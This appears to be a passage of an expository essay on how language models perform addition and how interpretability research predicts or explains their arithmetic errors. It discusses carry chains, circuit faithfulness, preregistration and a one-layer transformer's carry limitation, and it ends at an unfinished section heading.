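# Arithmetic errors in language models: predicted from the mechanism or explained afterwards

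## How language models add, and how their mechanisms are studied

A language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece. Given "147 + 255 =", a capable model usually produces 402. Training on large amounts of text adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its continuations. In the process, the model learns some way of adding, without a programmer writing in the rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how it adds by examining the parts of the trained network and tracing how they turn a question into an answer.

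Arithmetic has become one of the field's standard subjects because questions are easy to generate in bulk and each has one right answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions with numbers of up to two digits.

A mechanism account describes the internal steps a model uses to turn an arithmetic question into an answer. Correct answers alone are weak evidence for such an account, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers. Errors are more informative, because if a model handles carries by a shortcut, it should get particular sums wrong, and someone who knows the shortcut should be able to list them.

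Many published accounts address errors, which raises three questions. Which accounts predicted the inputs a model would get wrong before anyone tested them, and which explained errors researchers had already seen? How should we score the match between predicted and actual errors? Is arithmetic, where every right answer is known, too easy a test of the wider claim that knowing a mechanism lets us predict how a model behaves on untested inputs?

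### Column addition and carries

To add 147 and 255 on paper, one starts at the right. The units digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry makes it 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again. The hundreds digits give 1 + 2 = 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the answer is 402.

The column sum is the sum of the digits in one place before any carry is added. In this example the column sums are 12, 9 and 3, reading from the right. A column sum of 9, as in the tens column here, produces no carry by itself but becomes 10 when a carry arrives, so the column passes the carry along. A carry that runs through one or more such columns forms a carry chain. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, give the example 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry from the units runs through two columns. Reducing 555 to 554 changes the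 sum to 999, which is one digit shorter and differs from 1000 in every place.

Two random decimal digits form 100 equally likely pairs, which fall into three groups:

| Column sum | Pairs out of 100 | Carry to the next column on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 45 | Never |
| 9 | 10 | Only if a carry arrives from the right |
| 10 to 18 | 45 | Always |

The 45 in the last row is a special case of a general result. *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (Borodin, Diaconis and Fulman, 2009) gives the chance of a carry from two random digits in base *b* as 1/2 − 1/(2*b*), which is 0.45 in base ten. This applies to the units column, which has no incoming carry. Columns further left carry slightly more often, because an incoming carry produces another when the column's two digits sum to 9. For two numbers, a formula in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing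 Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives 0.45 for the first column, 0.495 for the second and 0.4995 for the third, approaching one half. The second value is the 0.45 chance that a carry starts in the column plus the 0.10 × 0.45 chance that one passes through it.

In 90% of random three-digit sums, the tens digits alone determine whether a carry reaches the hundreds. In the other 10%, the tens digits sum to 9, so a carry reaches the hundreds only if the units produce one, which happens in 4.5% of all sums. In longer numbers, two given neighbouring columns both sum to 9 in 1% of cases, and three in a row do so in 0.1%. A random sample therefore contains very few sums with long chains of such columns, and a model can score well on the sample while failing most of those sums.

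The most common of the nineteen possible column sums, 0 to 18, is 9, which occurs about 10 times in 100. An easy mistake is to treat all the sums as equally likely, which would put the frequency of a 9 at about 5 in 100.

### Writing the answer from the left

Someone adding on paper reaches the hundreds column last and already knows about the carry. A language model normally writes 402 from left to right, so it has to decide whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 before it writes anything, even though that depends on the 7 and the 5 in the units column. Quirke and Barez, who trained a small model on five-digit sums, note that for this reason it "can't use the human process".

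Correct addition is still possible under this constraint. The model has all the information it needs, because every digit of both numbers is in the input before the answer starts. Designers of electronic adders faced a related problem, the delay while a carry passes from column to column. They built hardware that determines for all columns at once which ones start a carry and which would pass one on, and then combines the results. A neural network could learn something similar within the limited computation it performs before each piece of output. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given model has learned it, and over how many columns.

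A model avoids the difficulty if it first writes out its working, units before tens. Quirke and Barez studied direct answers, as did Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) in *The Lookahead Limitation*. The latter paper uses 147 + 255 as an example of a sum whose first digit depends on a carry from the units.

### How models split numbers into tokens

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and model families split numbers into tokens differently. Of the three models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B use one token per digit, so they write 402 in three steps, while Llama-3-8B has a single token for 402 and writes it in one step. Both designs remain in use. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early versions of Llama split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions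 and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

The choice of tokens changes what the model has to learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens needs only the next digit at each step. A model with three-digit tokens must produce all of an answer such as 402 at once. This avoids the problem of digit order for three-digit answers, although the network must still work out the carries internally. With longer numbers, the problem returns at the boundaries between tokens.

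Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed that how numbers are split into tokens can affect how accurately a model adds them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Its sum with 3529456 is 11831536, which becomes 118, 315 and 36. The sum has one more digit than the numbers added, so its groups don't line up with theirs. Singh and Strouse added commas to make the models group digits from the right. On 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

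On a larger set of problems without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers added. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Most of the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would be added. Singh and Strouse found these patterns by inspecting wrong answers, without looking inside the models, and called the fourth-digit pattern "extremely surprising". It shows that the format of the numbers can concentrate errors in one place, so an account of the internal mechanism has to predict errors better than anyone could from the format alone.

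### Tools for looking inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. The activations of these components are the numbers they output for a given input.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose is responsible for a task. For addition, it might consist of a few attention heads that bring the operand digits to the position where the answer begins, and later MLPs that compute the answer from those digits.

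Ablation means overwriting a component's activation so that it no longer carries information about the input, and observing what goes wrong. Researchers may substitute zeros, an average over many inputs, or the activation from another input. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of each of their model's three attention heads with an average. On questions that need no carries, ablating the first or second head raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, only from 0.05 to 0.08. Ablating the third raised it to 3.7, so they concluded that this head does the basic adding of digits.

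Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model that represents each digit as a separate token answers 147 + 255 = 402 and 147 + 251 = 398. A researcher reruns the first sum but replaces one attention head's activation with its activation from the second. If the model now begins its answer with 3, that head's output helps determine whether the model carries a 1 into the hundreds place.

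A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on 500 more, to see whether the tens and units digits of the answer were already readable when the model wrote the hundreds digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but an intervention such as patching is needed to show that the model uses it.

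Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves once everything outside the circuit has been ablated. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use, the behaviour is a difference in preference, for instance how much more strongly the model favours 402 than 398:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

A score of 1 means the circuit shows the same average preference as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated. The score depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and showed that seemingly small changes in procedure could shift the score considerably. The score can even rank circuits wrongly. In experiments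 with automatically discovered circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs in which the more faithful circuit performed worse on new prompts, by an average of 11.75 percentage points in one group of such pairs.

### Why faithfulness says little about errors

Researchers usually measure faithfulness on questions that the model gets right, because they want to know how it adds when it succeeds. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, for example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used only correctly answered prompts for an arithmetic circuit that scored 0.96. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the circuit accounts for the model's errors.

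Adding the errors to the sample helps only to a limited extent. If a model answers 98 of 100 sums correctly and a circuit answers all 100 correctly, the two agree on 98 sums, but the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors. When a score is based on preference for the right answer, components that push the model towards wrong answers lower it, so a search for the best-scoring circuit tends to exclude them. Partly for this reason, Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures, one for how well a circuit performs the task and one for how closely it matches the full model, including harmful influences.

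Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers also reproduce its errors. They scored circuits separately on prompts that the model answered correctly and prompts that it got wrong. For the wrong answers, they counted a match only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer. Their main test was a name-completion task, in which the right continuation of "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. With activations outside the circuit replaced by their averages, four circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. One of them, which earlier researchers had built by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

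Many of the errors that the hand-built circuit failed to reproduce depended on components it had left out. When Zhang and colleagues restored attention heads at 63 selected places, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors on fresh prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

The gap does not appear in every task. When the task was completing code documentation, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct answers. Part of the gap can also come from close calls, where the model scores one answer barely above another and a small disturbance may change its choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on science questions shrank, and at least one reversed. In the name task the gap stayed large, with the hand-built circuit matching 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8%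 of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues included subtraction in their tests, where the model made 56 errors in 1,000 questions, but left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the test set. Checking an explanation of how a model adds against its errors therefore requires harder sums or a weaker model, so that there are enough errors to study.

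## What counts as predicting an error before the test

Once a model makes enough errors to study, researchers can compare them with an account of how the model adds. The strength of a match as evidence depends partly on what the researchers knew when they framed the account. To make a prospective prediction, someone must say which inputs the model will get wrong, or how it will get them wrong, before testing it on those inputs. "This model will answer 147 + 255 wrongly" qualifies only if the person making the statement hasn't seen the model's answer.

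Researchers also test explanations on held-out data, account for errors they have already seen, and fit rules to some errors before checking them on others of the same kind. These methods can be good science, but they don't require anyone to identify, before the test, an input that the model will get wrong.

### Procedures that resemble prediction

Machine learning researchers routinely fit candidate models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and measure the chosen one's performance on a test set used in neither step. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that even when done perfectly, this procedure only estimates performance on new examples from the same source. An account of how a model adds could therefore agree with the model on about 99% of new random sums and still be wrong about every sum in which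 the digits in two particular neighbouring columns each add up to 9.

Explaining a known error starts from the wrong answer. If a model answers 302 to 147 + 255, a researcher might reason that it used only the tens digits to determine the carry into the hundreds, and so missed the effect of the carry from the units. That may be right, but a model that leaves out every carry into the hundreds would also answer 302. The two explanations predict different answers to 147 + 293, where the tens digits produce a carry on their own. A model that uses the tens digits would correctly answer 440, while one that leaves out every carry into the hundreds would answer 340. The researcher makes a prediction by stating which answer to expect before running the sum.

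Fitting a rule to some errors and checking it on similar ones comes closer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) does this for what it calls close carry errors, which can arise at about one column in five. Its rule treats each such column as an independent chance of error, with probability *p*. In a problem with 15 such columns, typically about 75 digits long, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. For each model, the paper sets *p* to match the observed error rate. If half the problems had gone wrong, for example, *p* would be about 4.5%. The paper then compares how many of these columns the model got right before its first error with what the rule implies. The fit was often good, particularly for Gemma 3 27B.

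This check is some evidence for the rule, because the overall error rate doesn't determine where the first errors fall. But the check used the same errors that the authors had used to set *p*. The rule also gives only a probability of error, so it can't predict which of two problems with 15 such columns will fail.

### The dispute over novel facts

Philosophers of science call a theory's match with already known facts an accommodation, and they have long argued over whether a successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

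Karl Popper wrote, "Confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions", meaning predictions of something we wouldn't expect without the theory. By this standard, predicting that a model will do worse on sums with many carries is hardly risky. A riskier prediction is that the model will handle a carry through one column but fail whenever the carry runs through two.

Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes, in which scientists keep a hard core of claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. For Lakatos, a programme makes progress when these adjustments predict unexpected facts and some of the predictions are confirmed, but not when they only explain anomalies after they are found.

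Popper and Lakatos both tied novelty to what people knew when the theory appeared. By that standard, the details of Mercury's orbit were not novel evidence for general relativity, because astronomers knew them before Einstein built the theory. Yet physicists regard them as strong support for it. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it wasn't part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. This led to the idea of use-novelty, which says that a fact supports a theory if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory, regardless of when the fact became known. Mayo (2014) lists three senses of novelty in this debate. A fact may be novel because nobody yet knows it, because no available rival predicts it, or because the theorist didn't use it.

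If researchers derive an account of addition entirely from a network's weights, errors that someone else published years earlier could still support it under use-novelty, as long as the researchers didn't consult them.

John Worrall, an early defender of use-novelty, later argued that the simple rule can't be right as it stands. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) gives the example of a physicist who accepts that light is a wave and calculates the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of the bright and dark fringes in an experiment. The physicist used the measurement to build the hypothesis about the wavelength, but it is still excellent evidence for that value. However, it supports the value only on the assumption that light is a wave, and gives no reason to believe that assumption.

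Unconditional support, which applies to the underlying theory, can come in two ways. The theory may succeed in a different experiment once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, or a fact may follow from the theory's central idea without any adjustment. Worrall's example of the second is the apparent backward motion of the planets, which astronomers had known about for centuries. It follows from Copernicus's idea that we watch the planets from a moving Earth, while Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the orbits to get it. The coin-toss rule in *AI-rithmetic* has the same structure as the sodium example. The overall error rate is used to set *p*, so it gives the rule only conditional support. The position of the first error tests the assumption that the tosses are independent.

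Alan Musgrave objected that use-novelty makes evidence depend on scientists' biographies. If two scientists reach the same theory and only one of them used a certain fact, the fact would support the theory only for the scientist who didn't use it. Worrall answered that support depends on whether the underlying theory gives a reason for a particular value or leaves the value to be set from the data. Anyone can check this by examining the theory, without knowing the scientists' private histories.

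### Severe tests and overfitting

Mayo's criterion is how severe the test is, meaning how likely a hypothesis would be to fail it if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and then proposes the result as a hypothesis about the class average. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, yet it passes a test that is as severe as possible, because a wrong average would not fit the scores.

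A researcher who searches a model's wrong answers for patterns risks finding some that are due to chance. If 100 features of the sums have no real connection with failure, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about five of them. The same risk arose in a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some would probably have appeared by chance.

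Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the researcher's methods fail to guard against overfitting. Overfitting means fitting the accidents of a data set along with its real pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie proposes a theory after seeing all of it. Penny proposes hers after seeing only part, then predicts the rest accurately. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

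If we can examine the theories themselves, we may not need that evidence. One way to judge them is the Akaike score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An account of addition that added a special exception for every known error would fit perfectly, but each exception would increase the amount subtracted. Hitchcock and Sober argue that when we can calculate and compare two theories' scores, it no longer matters who predicted the data and who accommodated them.

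Others deny that timing can change what evidence supports. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground makes the hypothesis stronger. Worrall calls the order of theory and evidence "a complete historical irrelevance" and repeats the point against Patrick Maher in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*.

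Maher argues for the value of prediction with an example of 100 coin tosses. One person correctly predicts the first 99, while another watches them and then recites the sequence. Both say that the last toss will be heads. Most people trust the first person more, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange replied with a sequence in which tails and heads alternate. Both people then seem equally trustworthy about the last toss, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that predicting in advance matters most when the pattern in the data is hard to see.

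### The case for favouring prediction

Applied to arithmetic, the argument for giving more credit to predicted errors has four premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. *Someone who already knows a model's errors can shape an account to fit them.* Colin Howson and others object that an account, once stated, either implies a given error or doesn't, and its author's knowledge can't alter that. The objection works for precisely stated accounts. It is weaker against a loose one, such as "the model struggles with long carries", because the author can decide after the test how much failure counts as struggling.

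2. *An account shaped in this way would fit the errors even if it were false.* The exam average shows that this isn't always so. If a model drops the carry in every one of 1,000 failed sums, those failures are good evidence that it drops carries. They are much weaker evidence about which internal steps cause it to do so, since several mechanisms could produce the same answers.

3. *An account framed before the test would be unlikely to match the errors unless it were roughly right.* The match may have been easy, however. Anyone who knows column addition can make a task-only forecast that carries will cause trouble, without looking inside the model. A researcher who makes twenty forecasts may also get a few right by luck. And false theories sometimes predict well, as critics of scientific realism point out in the case of Ptolemy's astronomy.

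4. *Readers usually can't tell how much shaping went on, so the date of a prediction tells them something useful.* If they can inspect the account and count its adjustable parts, the date adds little. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, adds a consideration on the other side: data are less likely to have suffered manipulation in favour of a hypothesis if the hypothesis came later. Someone who has publicly forecast an error has a motive to find it.

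These objections defeat the idea that predicting a result before the test is valuable in itself, but not weak predictivism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for the view that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Successful prediction is most useful as a sign when an account is loosely worded, when researchers could have searched through many patterns, and when the result would have surprised someone who knew only the task. Many accounts of neural networks meet the first two conditions.

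### Five grades of account

Claims about arithmetic errors fall into five grades, according to what the authors knew and what an outsider can check.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Dated forecast | A public record shows that the prediction came before the test |
| Undated prediction | The authors state that the prediction came before the test, but no record shows it |
| Extension | The authors built the account after learning of some errors, then tested it on new kinds of input |
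| Post hoc explanation | The authors had already observed the errors when they framed the account |
| No account of errors | The authors describe how the model adds without addressing its mistakes |

Each claim is graded separately, so one paper can receive several grades. The grades rank how well a claim is protected against being tailored to the results, and a high grade doesn't make a claim true or important. An extension that passes a surprising test can be better evidence than a dated forecast that models will find carrying digits hard.

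The distinction between an extension and a post hoc explanation depends on what counts as a new kind of input. A reasonable criterion is that an input is of a new kind if someone who only expected the known errors to recur couldn't have predicted the result. If a model fails when the tens digits of two numbers sum to 9, more sums with that property are inputs of the same kind. Sums of three numbers are a new kind, because a carry can now be 2 and the ambiguous column totals are different. By this criterion, the coin-toss rule in *AI-rithmetic* is a post hoc explanation, although it passed a further check.

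Forecasts also differ in how much they specify. A forecast about a class of inputs might be that the model will often fail when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units produce a carry. A forecast about single inputs would list 147 + 255 as a failure and 147 + 293 as a success. A forecast of the exact wrong answer would add that the model will write 302 for the first sum. An account of the mechanism may support only some of these forecasts. If the model guesses at random whether a carry will arrive, a researcher who knows this can forecast that about half the sums in a class will fail, but not which ones. If the researcher also knows that the guess affects only the hundreds digit, they can forecast the wrong answer the model will give to any sum it fails.

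### Hard cases

Researchers sometimes have a hint that a model will make errors before they see a wrong answer. Suppose they group a small model's training questions by the kind of carry involved, plot the loss for each group, and find that one group's curve stays erratic. They then work out from the mechanism that the model must fail on 445 + 555, which belongs to that group, and test it. The curve had already suggested that the model would have trouble with the group, though not with that sum in particular. Claiming that the model has trouble with the whole group is therefore post hoc, but claiming that it has trouble with long carry chains within the group can still count as an extension, because the curve didn't separate long chains from short ones.

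Papers don't always report whether a prediction came before the test. Quirke and Barez state that their analysis predicted a rare high-loss case, but they also report a noisy loss curve for the group of questions that contains it. Without a record of whether the prediction or the curve came first, the claim counts as an undated prediction at most.

Behavioural work can also reveal a failure before anyone has explained it. Singh and Strouse reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5's errors cluster in the fourth digit of certain answers, so anyone who now derives that cluster from a mechanism is explaining a known fact. The derivation might be use-novel in Worrall's sense, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that the known result didn't influence it. It is safer to grade the known failure as post hoc and give separate credit for whatever the explanation adds, such as which sums fail within the cluster.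 Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, saw accuracy fall as they added more numbers before they framed their lookahead hypothesis, so that fall can't count as a prediction, but their later tests on sums sorted by carry pattern can earn a higher grade.

In other studies, researchers form a hypothesis on one model and test it on another. If they test a similar model on the same kinds of sum, they could predict its errors from the first model's errors without knowing the mechanism. This is a replication, and it leaves the grade unchanged. For example, Quirke and Barez's second model had a different random starting point and answer format but the same weakness. The test becomes an extension if the hypothesis implies that the new model should fail on different sums, perhaps because it splits numbers into different tokens, and the researchers check those sums.

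### What preregistration would add

Preregistration could show when a prediction was made. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes how researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that timestamps the entry. They do this before starting the study and later report any departure from the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed the practice for research on language technology. It also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study before its results exist, so that a failed prediction is as likely to be published as a successful one.

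Dating a prediction is of little use if the researchers can still choose how to score it. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread, in which the same data and model specification gave close to 100% accuracy in predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. They therefore ask researchers to register twice, once before training, when they fix the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines, and again before they open the test set. A registered forecast of arithmetic errors would need to specify the model version, the sums or the rule for generating them, what counts as a failure, and the task-only forecast it has to beat.

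Several workshops at major machine learning conferences have accepted only preregistered work, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), but two years later Søgaard and colleagues saw little sign that the workshops had changed the field's habits. In 2026 a number of papers listed predictions made before the experiments and included the ones that failed. *LawKAN* (2026) lists 130, of which 83 met their thresholds and 29 failed outright. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), 7 of 14 held, 4 failed and 3 had split results. Three of the five predictions about scaling in *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) failed, including the one that had motivated the experiment. This many failures is good evidence that the predictions were risky.

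*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies the idea to mechanistic interpretability, using numerical pass marks set before the analysis. Its authors argue that without such marks a sceptic can't tell whether a researcher has found a mechanism or "fit a story to noise", and that a researcher whose claim fails can quietly retreat to a weaker one.

The records behind these lists differ in strength. The *LawKAN* predictions come from an internal log that the authors later released. *Calibrating the Checksum* relies on the history of a code repository. Because authors can alter dates on their own machines, this history is more convincing if an outside service received each entry at the time. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on time-stamped files stored with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the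 file. The authors acknowledge that these are "local records, not a third-party registry". A hash proves that a file existed before the test only if someone outside the project had the hash by then.

Even a public registry can't show that researchers hadn't already looked at the results. In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, one speaker warns that people can explore the data first and register only what worked, which would make the entry a "post-diction". Researchers can also find an old hypothesis that fits their results and present it as the one they set out to test. Both risks are serious in arithmetic, because anyone with a downloaded model can try thousands of sums in private and choose from many published ideas about carries.

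One remedy is to register the forecast before the model exists. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) chose three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, before training any model with them. It then trained the models and kept them unexamined to test predictions it had already registered. The same procedure would suit small addition models, which take little compute to train. Researchers could study the mechanism in one model, publish a list of sums that unexamined models trained with other seeds should get wrong, and only then test those models.

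## Small trained transformers and the long carry chain

The strongest candidate for a real prediction of arithmetic errors concerns a network far smaller than any commercial language model. Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads only to add pairs of five-digit numbers. They worked out the algorithm it appeared to use and reported that this algorithm fails when a carry has to travel through several columns. In their introduction, they describe the failure as "predicted by analysis and proved to exist via experimentation". If the analysis did come first, they used the model's algorithm to predict which sums it would get wrong.

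### How the one-layer model adds

The model receives each digit as a separate token and always writes a six-digit answer, with a leading zero if necessary, so 11111 + 22222 gives 033333. Quirke and Barez describe its method in terms of three subtasks, each of which concerns a single column:

- Base add gives the last digit of the column sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2.
- Make carry tests whether the column sum is 10 or more.
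- Sum to 9 tests whether the column sum is exactly 9.

Quirke and Barez explain in *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers, ICLR 2024* (2024), the page accompanying their code, that each attention head handles one column at a time. To produce the thousands digit, one head does the base add for the thousands column. A second determines whether the sum of the hundreds column is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A third determines whether the sum of the tens column is 10 or more. These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways, and the MLP block turns each combination into an answer digit.

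The heads shift one column at each step to produce the other digits. Quirke and Barez checked this by ablating all three heads, one step at a time, and recording which digits went wrong on more than 100 hand-picked questions and 64 random ones. Ablating the step that computes the thousands digit made only that digit wrong in 85 answers, while the next most common pattern of wrong digits occurred 5 times. This suggests that the model computes each digit separately, without passing a running carry from one to the next.

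This method limits how far a carry can travel. When the model computes the thousands digit, the head assigned to the tens column tests only the two digits in that column. If they sum to 9 and a carry arrives from the units, the tens column produces a carry that the head doesn't detect.

### Which sums the pseudocode gets wrong

Quirke and Barez published the algorithm as pseudocode, so anyone can work out its errors by hand. Number the columns from the right and let *s*(*i*) be the column sum in column *i*. The pseudocode estimates the carry into column *i* as follows:

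estimated carry = 1 if *s*(*i*−1) ≥ 10, or if *s*(*i*−1) = 9 and *s*(*i*−2) ≥ 10; otherwise 0

It then adds this estimate to *s*(*i*) and keeps the last digit. Correct addition differs only in that, when column *i*−1 sums to 9, it also counts a carry that passes through column *i*−2. The estimate is therefore wrong only when columns *i*−1 and *i*−2 both sum to 9 and a carry enters column *i*−2.

As written, the pseudocode returns five digits for a five-digit sum and never produces the leading 1 of an answer such as 100000. If the same rule also supplies the leading digit, 77778 + 22222 comes out as 099000:

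| Answer digit | Column sum | Estimated carry | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Leading digit | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The carry from the units reaches the tens and the hundreds but not the thousands. It stops at the same place in the shorter sum 445 + 555, so the pseudocode gives 000000 instead of 001000.

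A failure requires a column that sums to 10 or more, followed on its left by two columns that each sum to 9. In a five-digit sum, there are three places where this can happen:

| Carry starts in | Columns that sum to 9 | First wrong digit | Answer too low by | Share of random sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Tens, hundreds | Thousands | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Tens | Hundreds, thousands | Ten-thousands | 10,000 | 0.45% |
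| Hundreds | Thousands, ten-thousands | Leading digit | 100,000 | 0.45% |

Each share is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1. No sum belongs in two rows, because the column where the carry starts in one row must sum to 9 in every row above it. So the shares add up to 1.35%, or 13,500 failures per million random sums. The pseudocode also determines the wrong answer in each case, which is always too low by exactly the amount shown.

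The total failure rate depends on which digits the rule covers. Quirke and Barez do not explain the algorithm for the top digits, which may differ from the one for the middle digits. For example, the leading digit has no column to add, so a spare head could examine one more column. If the model gets the leading digit right whenever the other five are right, the failure rate falls to 0.90%. If the rule applies only to the middle digits, so that the ten-thousands digit adds no failures either, the rate falls to 0.45%.

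One could predict from the task alone only that long carry chains would be hard. The pseudocode also gives an exact cut-off, since it implies that the model should handle a carry through one column that sums to 9 but fail when there are two in a row. The position of the cut-off greatly affects the failure rate. A model that could not carry through even one such column would get 17.4% of random five-digit sums wrong, while one that failed only when there were three or more in a row would get 0.09% wrong.

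### Whether the prediction came first

The earliest document is Quirke's *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), a report from a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety group. Quirke tried to explain the training of a one-layer addition model by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which the loss on each answer digit had dropped suddenly, at a different point for each digit. He suggested that the model was learning separate subtasks. These were the same three that later appeared in the paper, plus two that used the results of the carry and sum-to-9 tests.

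In the hackathon report, Quirke did not predict that long chains would fail. He estimated that base add alone would give the right digit 50% of the time, that using carries would add 45 percentage points, and that the sum-to-9 test would add the last 5. These figures total 100%, which leaves no room for a lasting failure. Quirke also noted that passing a carry through one column could affect the next, a step the later pseudocode leaves out.

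Quirke proposed several experiments to locate the neurons responsible for each subtask and switch them off, but had not yet run any. The proposed test sums would not have exposed the failure either. In 33333 + 88888, every column produces its own carry. In 12345 + 87654, every column sums to 9 but no carry starts. In 22662 + 22342, a carry passes through just one column that sums to 9, which the pseudocode handles correctly.

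Quirke and Barez describe the discovery of this failure in different ways within their paper. In the introduction, they claim to have predicted it and confirmed the prediction by experiment. In the abstract, they write only that they "identify a rare scenario characterized by high loss, which we explain". In the training section, they report finding the problem in graphs of the loss, and an appendix contains the noisy curve for sum-to-9 questions.

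These descriptions are compatible. Quirke and Barez may have derived the limit from the attention heads and then plotted the losses to check it. They may equally have noticed the erratic curve, looked for a reason, and then confirmed that particular long chains fail. The pseudocode doesn't show which came first. They introduce it as handling "simple (but not cascading)" cases, so they already knew about the limit when they wrote that.

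Quirke and Barez changed their data generator to produce more long carry chains because these are rare. All four of their examples, including 54321 + 45679, contain at least three columns in a row that sum to 9 and pass on a carry. They had therefore picked out these sums as a special group before they finished training on the enriched data. But this doesn't show that they predicted the model would still fail on them after that training.

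On this evidence, the claim that the models fail on long carry chains is an undated prediction. If the loss curve came first, the claim would count only as an extension.

A dated history of the research notebook could settle whether the authors predicted the failure or explained it afterwards. The notebook creates, trains and analyses the model, and it labels simple sum-to-9 test questions, such as 25 + 79, separately from cascades, such as 123 + 877. The history would need to show when the authors first plotted the loss by category, when they first wrote that a carry through two columns would fail, and when they first ran the model on such a sum. If they wrote the prediction before doing the other two, the introduction would be right in the strongest sense. The public code repository may not go back far enough, because the authors planned to upload the notebook only after publication.

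### Comparing the rule with measured failures

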